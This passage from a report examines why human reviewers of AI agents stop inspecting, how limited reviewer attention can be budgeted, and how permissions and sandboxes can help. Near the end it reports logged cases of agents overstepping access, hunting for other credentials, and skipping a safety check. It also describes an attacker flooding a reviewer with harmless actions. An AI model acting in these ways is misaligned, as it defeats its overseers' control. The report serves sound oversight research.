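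No laboratory has piloted comprehension audits, so the replies to all of these objections remain untested. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial of at least 22 audits over three months, none of which could stop a release. The trial would require about 1,000 hours in total from two outside auditors and about 150 from the laboratory's staff, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. One aim is for auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time.

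A trial that found few gaps would be hard to interpret, as Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, because the staff might understand their work well or the audit might be too easy. To find out which, the auditors could adapt the idea of a planted error by including a few engineers who had taken over their work from a colleague only that week. The auditors would not know which engineers these were. If these engineers passed as often as everyone else, the audit would be too easy.

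## Working out why reviewers stopped inspecting

Planted errors can show that reviewers miss faults, but not why, and a remedy for one cause may be useless against another. A break helps a reviewer whose attention has faded over an afternoon, but not one who can no longer follow the code or one who has correctly worked out that most of it isn't worth reading. Much of the evidence about causes comes from studies of people watching radar screens, X-ray images and cockpit instruments, and some of it applies better to AI review than the rest.

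### Attention that fades during a watch

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, despite extensive training and strong motivation. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the clock test. A pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps, and people had to report its rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments found that this *vigilance decrement* is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15.

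Mackworth also tested remedies. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call during the session, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. People may get worse at telling a signal from everything else (lower *sensitivity*), want to be surer before they report one (a stricter *criterion*), or stop looking for moments at a time (*lapses*). Experiments in the 1960s supported the first two explanations. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity was an artefact. People in these tests raise so few false alarms that a stricter criterion can hardly reduce the number further, so it shows up only as missed signals, which looks like lower sensitivity. Other researchers dispute this,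 but one large data set that seemed to show lost sensitivity showed lapses instead once the analysis allowed for them. Klein and Feltmate expect that several explanations are true at once.

A team can partly separate these explanations by recording how often reviewers refuse sound work as well as how often they catch planted errors. If reviewers adopt a stricter criterion for refusing work, both rates fall as the session goes on. If only their sensitivity falls, they catch fewer errors but refuse at least as much sound work as before. Lapses also lower both rates, because a reviewer who isn't looking refuses nothing, but they should produce some approvals too fast for anyone to have read the item.

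The clock test most closely resembles watching a running agent, where the sign of trouble may be gone in a second. Approval prompts and pull requests stay open until someone responds, so the vigilance decrement is only one possible explanation for the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, who also had other work to do. Extra work can help or hurt. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with up to 36 sources of signals in which people showed little or no decline over several hours. In another experiment it describes, with three displays, the decline began with the first signal.

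### Faults too rare to look for

Rare targets are easy to miss even when they stay in view. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search artificial baggage X-rays for weapons and tools. The searchers missed about 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and about 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same *prevalence effect*, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Their targets are often even rarer. In North American breast screening, three or four women in a thousand have cancer, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes.

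Part of the effect comes from habit. When nearly every answer is "nothing there", people start to give that answer before they have finished looking. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could take back their last answer, although later experiments with harder images still produced many misses. This suggests a simple safeguard for approval prompts, which is to give people a few seconds to cancel an approval before the action runs. But cancelling helps only if the person notices the danger just after approving. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the images contained a target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute the misses mainly to wandering thoughts, which a chance to cancel would not prevent.

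*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises a later series of experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Neither forcing people to answer more slowly nor having them search in pairs helped. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also led to more false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no more sensitive than having two people screen the images. Planted errors may therefore be more useful for measuring a problem than for fixing it.

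The prevalence effect implies that reviewers will miss a larger share of faults as agents improve, but this doesn't cancel the improvement. In the baggage experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose about fourfold, so the number of missed targets per thousand bags still fell by a factor of about 12. It is dangerous to keep assuming the old catch rate, so a team that measured its reviewers when one change in ten was faulty should measure them again when one in a hundred is.

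### Steady automation and competing work

*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment, in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

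After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed nearly all of them, however reliable the automation was. The lapses evidently depended on having other work to do. Some people in the constant group had unreliable automation, which suggests that steadiness lowered their guard more than quality did. An agent whose work is consistently mediocre could have the same effect.

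Complacency does not have to involve a character flaw. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simple learning network that has no attitudes but still reproduces the basic effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the recovery when people occasionally take back control.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review of the evidence that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The reviewer's other work is therefore an obvious thing for a team to change. Someone who approves an agent's actions while writing different code is in much the same position as the people in the simulator. Setting aside an hour for review puts that person closer to those who only had to monitor.

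### Losing track of what the system is doing

Some overseers look at the right moment but no longer understand what they see. *Situation awareness* means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in a navigation task, using an expert system with five levels of control, from no assistance to full automation. When the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions on their own. They had perceived the basic facts as well as the other participants had, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one.

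In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure, especially once the automation chose actions as well as supplying information. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off in 2020 among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Years of training may let professional operators keep track of a system that a student could not follow.

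Coding agents choose actions almost by definition. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) explains that this removes a test of the programmer's understanding, because someone who doesn't understand unfamiliar code usually can't change it successfully. A reviewer can approve an agent's change without that test once it passes the automated tests, and may sincerely believe they understood it. People also tend to overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism, and fluent code encourages this. Spinellis ends by advising reviewers to be even more vigilant, a remedy that failed in Mackworth's experiments.

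### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge combined several of these problems into one argument about industrial plants and aircraft. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable or inefficient.
2. They cannot automate all of it, so they leave the operator with whatever they could not automate, along with watching the system and taking over when it fails.
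3. People are poor at watching a system on which very little happens. They also cannot check each decision in real time if the computer decides faster, or from more information, than a person can manage.
4. Taking over requires practised skill and a current picture of the process. An operator who rarely intervenes loses the skill and has little reason to keep the picture up to date.
5. The failures that reach the operator tend to be unusual, so they demand more skill than routine work did.

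Better automation therefore leaves operators less prepared for the times when they still have to intervene. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant bring skills from years of manual work, which their successors will never acquire. The most successful systems may need the largest investment in operator training, even though their operators rarely have to act.

The argument depends on the second premise. If an automatic shutdown can deal with a failure safely, the operator's loss of skill matters much less. The fourth premise applies unevenly to software, because a developer who reviews an agent's code but also writes code still gets practice, while one who only approves the agent's code does not.

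### Whether overseeing degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI weakens the critical judgement, awareness and expertise needed to supervise it. They also describe how careless approvals could feed back into training.

Much of the cited evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised it. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This may reflect less effort during the task, and it does not show that the writers lost an ability.

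Shen and Tamkin measured ability directly in experiments where 52 mostly junior developers learned a programming library. Those who learned with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test taken without AI, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it about concepts scored higher than people who had it do the work. This is good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill that reviewers need, but it doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose that skill.

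Evidence of actual loss of skill comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

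A study of airline pilots complicates the claim by Mitchell and colleagues. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. How well they did these tasks seemed to depend on how actively they normally followed what the automation was doing. If that is right, attentive oversight helps preserve skill, and oversight would mainly degrade the skills of overseers who have already disengaged.

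Some people object that users will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent as it carries out a plan, that reports of mental fatigue are already accumulating, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The comparison with search engines is weak, but the reports of fatigue do not show that the problem will last. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, resolved many more silent defects after they had seen their first results.

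People adapt when they find out they were wrong. Someone who follows a bad search result usually finds out within minutes, but a fault that a reviewer approved may surface months later in another team's work, if at all. So the objection is most plausible where reviewers get prompt feedback, which an organisation can arrange.

### When checking less is the right choice

These explanations all treat a fall in inspection as a failure. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Nobody can look at everything at once, so even an ideal observer misses some signals. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

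For code review, a simple version compares the cost of an inspection with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a change is faulty, *L* the loss if the fault gets through and *k* the cost of the inspection, with *d* as before. Inspection pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*

In an example with invented numbers, an agent submits 1,000 changes. Each inspection costs $20 of a reviewer's time and finds 70% of faults.

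| | Payment system | Internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 100 | 900 |
| Chance that a change is faulty | 2% | 1% |
| Loss from each missed fault | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected saving from one inspection | $700 | $7 |

The best policy is to inspect every change to the payment system and none to the internal tools, which means inspecting 10% of all changes. The 1,000 changes contain 11 faults on average, two in the payment system and nine in the tools. A reviewer who follows this policy catches an average of 1.4 of them, or only 13%. Inspecting the other 900 changes would cost $18,000 and prevent about $6,300 of losses.

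A reviewer who inspected 100 changes at random would have the same inspection rate as the one who chose well, but would prevent about $7,600 of losses instead of $70,000. To know whether its reviewers are complacent, a team therefore has to look at which items they skip. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed opted for "efficient, not perfect, oversight", which could describe either reviewer.

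*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a standard of this kind to earlier flight-simulation data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. The best strategy in this model did not depend on the automation's reliability, whereas in the code example it does, so a researcher's judgment of an overseer can depend on how the researcher sets up the costs.

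The argument that skipping inspections is rational has limits. Someone who never inspects the internal tools won't notice if the fault rate rises from 1% to 5%, at which point an inspection would save $35 and be worth doing. It is therefore worth inspecting a small random sample even when each inspection loses money. Rare disasters can also change the calculation. If one tool change in 100,000 contained a fault that would cost $10 million, and inspection were as likely to find it as any other fault, that alone would add $70 to the value of each inspection and make inspecting worthwhile. Nobody can estimate such a small chance accurately from a team's own records.

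### Workload, incentives and shared responsibility

Reviewers may also skip work they know they should read. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. That left less than 15 seconds per answer, so even a reviewer with perfect attention would have had to skip most of the reasoning. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the system was likely to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

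The reviewer's incentives can differ from the organisation's. In the example above, inspecting a payment change saves the company $700 on average. If the reviewer feels only 1% of the loss, through embarrassment or a worse appraisal, the inspection is worth $7 to them and costs $20 of time they could have spent on work that earns credit. It then makes sense for the reviewer to approve the change unread, even though this is bad for the company. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets and not assigning oversight to people who benefit from the approval, which would rule out developers reviewing their own agent's code.

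Responsibility can also become so widely shared that nobody acts on it. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Suppose a reviewer working alone inspects half of all changes. Two such reviewers, choosing changes independently, would together inspect 75% if neither relaxed. If each relied on the other and inspected only a quarter, they would together inspect 44%, less than one reviewer alone.

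Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found something close to this in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000). Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation failed to report, and as likely to follow its wrong advice. An AI review at the top of a pull request could persuade people that someone has already checked, just as a second human reviewer could. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations explicitly assign each overseer's tasks and provide the time and resources for them. It also warns against making people responsible for preventing harm that they cannot prevent.

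### Training, instructions and accountability

The usual response to a missed fault is to remind everyone to be careful, but the evidence that this works is poor. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, training about the bias did make people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to overlook problems the automation had not reported. Most approvals of unread code are closer to the second kind of error.

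Accountability has worked better. In another experiment from 2000, *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds than people who were accountable for something else or for nothing. The benefit therefore depends on what people are accountable for, and a reviewer who has to explain a slow queue is wrongly being held accountable for speed.

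Stating in the review policy that reviewers are accountable may not make them inspect the work. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made little difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, although they may have been more careful people anyway. Requiring reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen approvals each month would probably do more than a statement in the policy.

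### Matching the cause to the remedy

A quick experiment can narrow down the causes. Reviewers are given work with a few planted errors early in the day, with enough time and no other tasks. If they still miss most of the errors, they probably lack skill or don't understand what the agent was doing. If they catch them, they have the skill, but something about their normal working conditions keeps them from using it. Reviewers can do better than usual because a test makes them pay more attention, so catching the errors is weaker evidence than missing them.

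Several causes often operate together, but the table gives the pattern each would produce alone. The patterns and remedies for software are partly inferred from the older research, since nobody has tested the whole set on people who review AI work.

| Cause | Pattern in the data | Remedy it suggests | Remedy it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Catch rate falls within a session and recovers after a break | Short sessions, interruptions, prompt feedback | Urging people to concentrate |
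| Rare faults | Miss rate rises as faults become rarer, even early in a session | Bursts of planted errors with feedback; a chance to cancel | Forced delays; two people searching together |
| Complacency | Misses rise after a steady run, but only when reviewers have other work | Time set aside for review; occasional manual work | Practice and reminders |
| Lost situation awareness | Reviewers open the work but cannot explain what the agent did | A part in the agent's decisions along the way | A sudden request to take over |
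| Lost or missing skill | Misses continue when reviewers are fresh and unhurried | Regular work without AI | Breaks, bonuses and extra time |
| Rational skipping | Inspection falls on low-risk work and rises again when the risk does | Accurate fault rates; automated checks for low-risk work | An order to read everything |
| Overload | Inspection falls as the queue grows and recovers when it shrinks | Fewer items or more reviewers' time | Longer explanations and more warnings |
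| Incentives to ship | Inspection falls near deadlines or where output earns rewards | Accountability for accuracy; a reviewer with no stake in approval | Better review tools |
| Diffused responsibility | Each person inspects less when another reviewer or an AI check is present | One named person for each decision | Another approver |

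## Choosing which decisions still go to a person

Several of these causes get worse with each extra item a reviewer receives. Every approval request takes some of a reviewer's limited attention, even when nothing is wrong with the action. An organisation can therefore decide in advance which decisions should get that attention.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable at first and then tires. Let *C* be the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring, and let the load be the number handled so far. Up to *C*, the chance *r* that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is 1. After that,

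*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02(load − *C*))

Each request beyond the reviewer's capacity lowers *r* by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous action at the 50th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents. An automated filter scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. A low threshold tires the reviewer, while a high one lets dangerous actions run without review. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

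The reviewers in this study were simulated, and Turan acknowledges that the finding that asking about everything is less safe follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. About two-thirds of the 125 actions were ones that a person should have approved or refused, a far larger share than in ordinary work, so the 64% figure is not a target.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, a few of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day, and a reviewer can check 25 before tiring. If the agent asks about all 200, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25, an average of 59% of those in the next 40, and 20% of those in the last 135, or about 38% overall. If a filter instead sends the reviewer only 20 actions, including 80% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer doesn't tire and catches every dangerous action sent, which is 80% of the day's total.

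Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about 17% of clearly dangerous commands early in a session. The last column of the table starts from that rate, on the assumption that tiredness reduces it in the same proportion.

| What the reviewer sees | Catch rate if a fresh reviewer misses nothing | Catch rate if a fresh reviewer catches 17% |
|---|---|---|
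| All 200 actions in the order they arise | 38% | 6% |
| Only the filter's 20 | 80% | 14% |
| All 200, with the filter's 20 first | 86% | 15% |

With the more realistic reviewer, the filter more than doubles the catch rate, but 86% of dangerous actions still get through. Even a perfect filter could not raise the catch rate above 17%, so reviewers also have to catch more of the dangerous actions they see. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw a request's consequences refused 76% of unsafe requests. At that rate, a person reviewing the filter's 20 requests would catch 61% of dangerous actions. Those volunteers took about 33 seconds per decision, so 20 requests would take 11 minutes and 200 would take nearly two hours.

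The bottom row of the table shows that, in this model, extra requests do harm only when they come before the dangerous ones. A team can sort a queue of pull requests so that the riskiest come first, and then reviewing the rest can only help. An agent waiting at an approval prompt needs an answer immediately, so the practical option is for it to ask less often.

Teams should set one quota of requests per reviewer and make all the agents that person supervises share it. If ten agents each send the same reviewer 20 well-chosen requests, the reviewer gets 200, and the catch rate falls from 80% to 30% even if the reviewer misses nothing when fresh. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems in which agents work together.

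An attacker could also use up the budget on purpose by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with two filters and found that the more selective one forced the attacker to add more harmless actions but didn't prevent the attack. When the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the filter sent 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions, but with 250 it succeeded about 80% of the time.

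### When the agent decides whether to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an arrangement in which the agent chooses when to involve a person. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks, while the person simultaneously decides whether to trust the agent or check it. A check takes place only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to check. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead, because Overman and Bayati deliberately gave the person no way to override an agent that doesn't ask.

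Their main guarantee is that, if the agent benefits from acting instead of asking at some step, the person cannot be worse off as a result. It requires two conditions:

- The interaction is a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single shared score, Φ, reflects both sides' incentives. Whenever one side changes its strategy alone, the value of the game to that side changes by exactly as much as Φ does.
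- Being asked does not benefit the person in itself. More precisely, the part of the person's value that Φ leaves out, *U*, does not fall when the agent stops asking. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, Φ does not fall. The person's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in *U*. Neither change is negative, so the person's value does not fall. A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for checking.

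A stronger result also holds when the two sides share a reward. If at least one pair of strategies never leads to an unsafe action, then one of the safe pairs involves the least oversight. With that pair, neither side can reduce oversight further on its own without making the system unsafe. The designer has to specify which actions are unsafe.

Neither result guarantees that the person pays attention. In one experiment, Overman and Bayati used a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and checking. Those penalties give the following shared rewards for a single action that is certain to be unsafe unless a check replaces it.

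| | Person trusts | Person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the agent to ask and the person to check. But doing either without the other only adds work. Neither side can improve matters alone, so an agent that never asks and a person who never checks can remain stuck that way. The main guarantee still holds in this case. When the agent stops asking someone who approves everything, that person is no worse off, because the requests gave them no protection.

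Overman and Bayati's simulated players did learn to cooperate. In a small grid world, the researchers placed lava across a route the agent had already learned. The simulated overseer could only pick a random action that avoided the lava, but violations still fell from about 15% to zero. The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant received vague instructions, such as to place a first trade of an unspecified amount. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones.

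A language model also played the human in those scenarios, and it checked 99.8% of the time at risky points. It had trained on the shared reward and could not get tired or bored, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn when to ask a reliable overseer. Anthropic found that in ordinary use, Claude Code paused for clarification on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. That doesn't show that it asked at the most dangerous moments, and many of its questions were probably about what the user wanted.

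### Stakes and reversibility

The choice of which actions to send to a person should begin with how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. How a command looks is a poor guide. One command in Turan's test set deletes a folder of downloaded software packages, which looks alarming but is harmless because the developer can download them again. The agent should ask before running another command in the set, which discards work the developer has not yet copied to the shared project, because that loss may be permanent.

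The table gives a reasonable starting point, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Let it run and inspect a sample later | Include it in a plan that a person approves |
| Large loss | Let it run only if someone would notice the damage in time to undo it | Ask first, or block it if the agent never needs it |

People will disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model label 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Real reviewers may differ more or less than this, but an instruction to "ask about risky actions" leaves a lot open to interpretation. The organisation should write down which losses it will accept, with examples.

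The rule also has to account for how each request reduces the attention left for later ones. Suppose a reviewer has just passed their capacity and will see 20 more requests that day, each with an expected loss of $100 if nobody checks it. In Turan's model, one extra request lowers the catch rate on each of those 20 by two percentage points. That costs 20 × 0.02 × $100 = $40 on top of the reviewer's time, so a request that was worth making earlier in the day may no longer be.

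The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that an AI system can register high uncertainty and carry on if its designers gave it no explicit way to defer, so teams should not assume that uncertainty will make it hand over a difficult case. The designers of a system that assesses welfare claims could instead require it to alert an official whenever a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income, an explicit trigger that is also easy to test.

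### Single actions or whole plans

Approving one plan can replace approving many single actions. If the 200 daily actions belong to ten tasks, a reviewer could approve each task's plan and inspect each finished result, for a total of 20 reviews. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions, which at least suggests that they read the plans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.

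Reviewing more actions at once also reveals faults that can't be seen in any single action. In the earlier example of the auditor and the invoices, each step looked harmless alone, and only someone who saw both together could spot the problem.

But a plan states only what the agent intends to do. Developers sometimes treat it as a reliable account of what the agent will do, and their approval doesn't cover later departures from the plan. Reviewing the finished result happens too late to prevent the agent from deleting a database. So the agent should still ask before any action that could do serious damage and is hard to undo, and before any step outside the approved plan. A plan also takes longer to read than a one-line command, so someone who could handle 25 prompts may not be able to handle 20 plans.

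### Who reviews

The reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise a fault and the authority to refuse the work, and should have no personal interest in approving it. For the most serious decisions, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person check the case independently. It also recommends recording how often they disagree and agreeing in advance on who settles disputes. Independence is essential because people inspect less when they think someone else is checking, so each reviewer should record a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

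Some questions should not go to the person at the approval prompt. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system. They also describe compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient, while a developer checks whether the system's accuracy is declining across all patients. The radiologist sees too few cases to detect a slow decline, and asking them to watch for it would only use up their attention.

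### When people review, and how much friction helps

The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight, and "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. It gives no number for the maximum workload. A team can estimate its own maximum by planting errors at random points in review sessions and finding where the catch rate starts to fall.

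Breaks have the best evidence, although it comes from Mackworth's clock test, which is a poor match for code review. EDPS and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, but neither reports a trial with people who oversee AI. In software, rotation brings in reviewers who know less about the project, so it is probably best to rotate people between reviewing and writing code on the same project. This also maintains the skills reviewers need.

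Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer is meant to stop that answer from influencing the reviewer. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

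Before looking at an agent's change, a code reviewer could write down one thing the change must do. For the billing task described earlier, they might note that a refund should cancel an equal charge. This takes under a minute and gives them a relevant check to carry out, whereas writing every change independently first would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose asking people questions at high-stakes moments, such as which assumption an approval depends on. If every request came with such a question, people would probably learn to answer by reflex as well. Answering takes attention, so these questions belong on the few requests where an error would be serious.

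### When the law requires a person

An organisation cannot always choose to leave people out. The AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to it must be able to:

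- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

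According to the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these duties will not apply until December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for.

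A company cannot avoid these duties by involving a person in the system's decisions. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (May 2026), human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. These guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans separate ones on how to meet the requirements. For now, it is unclear how much inspection would count as effective oversight. Article 14 doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or require anyone to measure how many errors that person catches.

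This leaves the law open to criticism for creating someone to blame without giving them control, the danger Gaube and colleagues warn about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the overseer absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

The EDPS gives an example from Britain, where the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. Even overseers with the formal power to overrule a system may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right.

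Article 14 partly addresses the criticism, because an overseer who can override the output and stop the system has more control than Ofqual's advisers had. Removing the duty would also make it easier for an organisation to leave nobody able to refuse. But the power to override is little use to someone who has 15 seconds per case. The criticism is therefore strongest when an organisation makes someone responsible for oversight but sets a workload that makes inspection impossible.

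Under the EDPS checklist, overseers should be able to halt the whole system without reprisal if they suspect a general problem, and a failure should lead to an investigation of its causes rather than a search for a scapegoat. The EDPS also advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, but any organisation could adopt these measures.

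Legally required reviews should come out of the attention budget first. Two people have to confirm each biometric match before anyone acts on it, so acting on 100 matches a day takes 200 confirmations. If each person can do 25 a day properly, the organisation needs eight reviewers or has to reduce the number of matches.

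## Setting limits and tests that need no human reader

Even when overseers allocate their attention well, they leave most of an agent's actions uninspected. Making those actions safer requires lowering *m*, the chance that automated checks miss a fault. Some safeguards lower *m* without needing a person or an AI reviewer to judge anything while they operate. For example, an agent that doesn't have the password to a database cannot delete it, even if its user approves every prompt without reading it.

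These safeguards still need people, but earlier and less often, and not to approve individual actions. Someone has to set the permissions, write the tests and state what a proof should prove. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that even with good automated checks, people must decide what the system should do, answer for it and be able to halt it.

### Restricted permissions and isolated environments

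A permission limit blocks a type of action whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. An isolated environment, or *sandbox*, goes further by confining the agent to a workspace with no access to the network or the rest of the computer unless someone grants it.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped. One agent tried to restructure a live database, and another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A sandbox that contained neither the token nor the database password would have prevented both. In two other examples adapted from the log, an agent that got a login error started searching configuration files for other tokens, and an agent whose deployment failed a safety check retried with an option that skipped the check. A limit therefore works only if the agent cannot find another way in or switch the limit off.

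Limits also do not prevent harm that an agent can do using only the access its task requires. In the earlier auditor example, the agent had permission both to read the invoices and to email the auditor.

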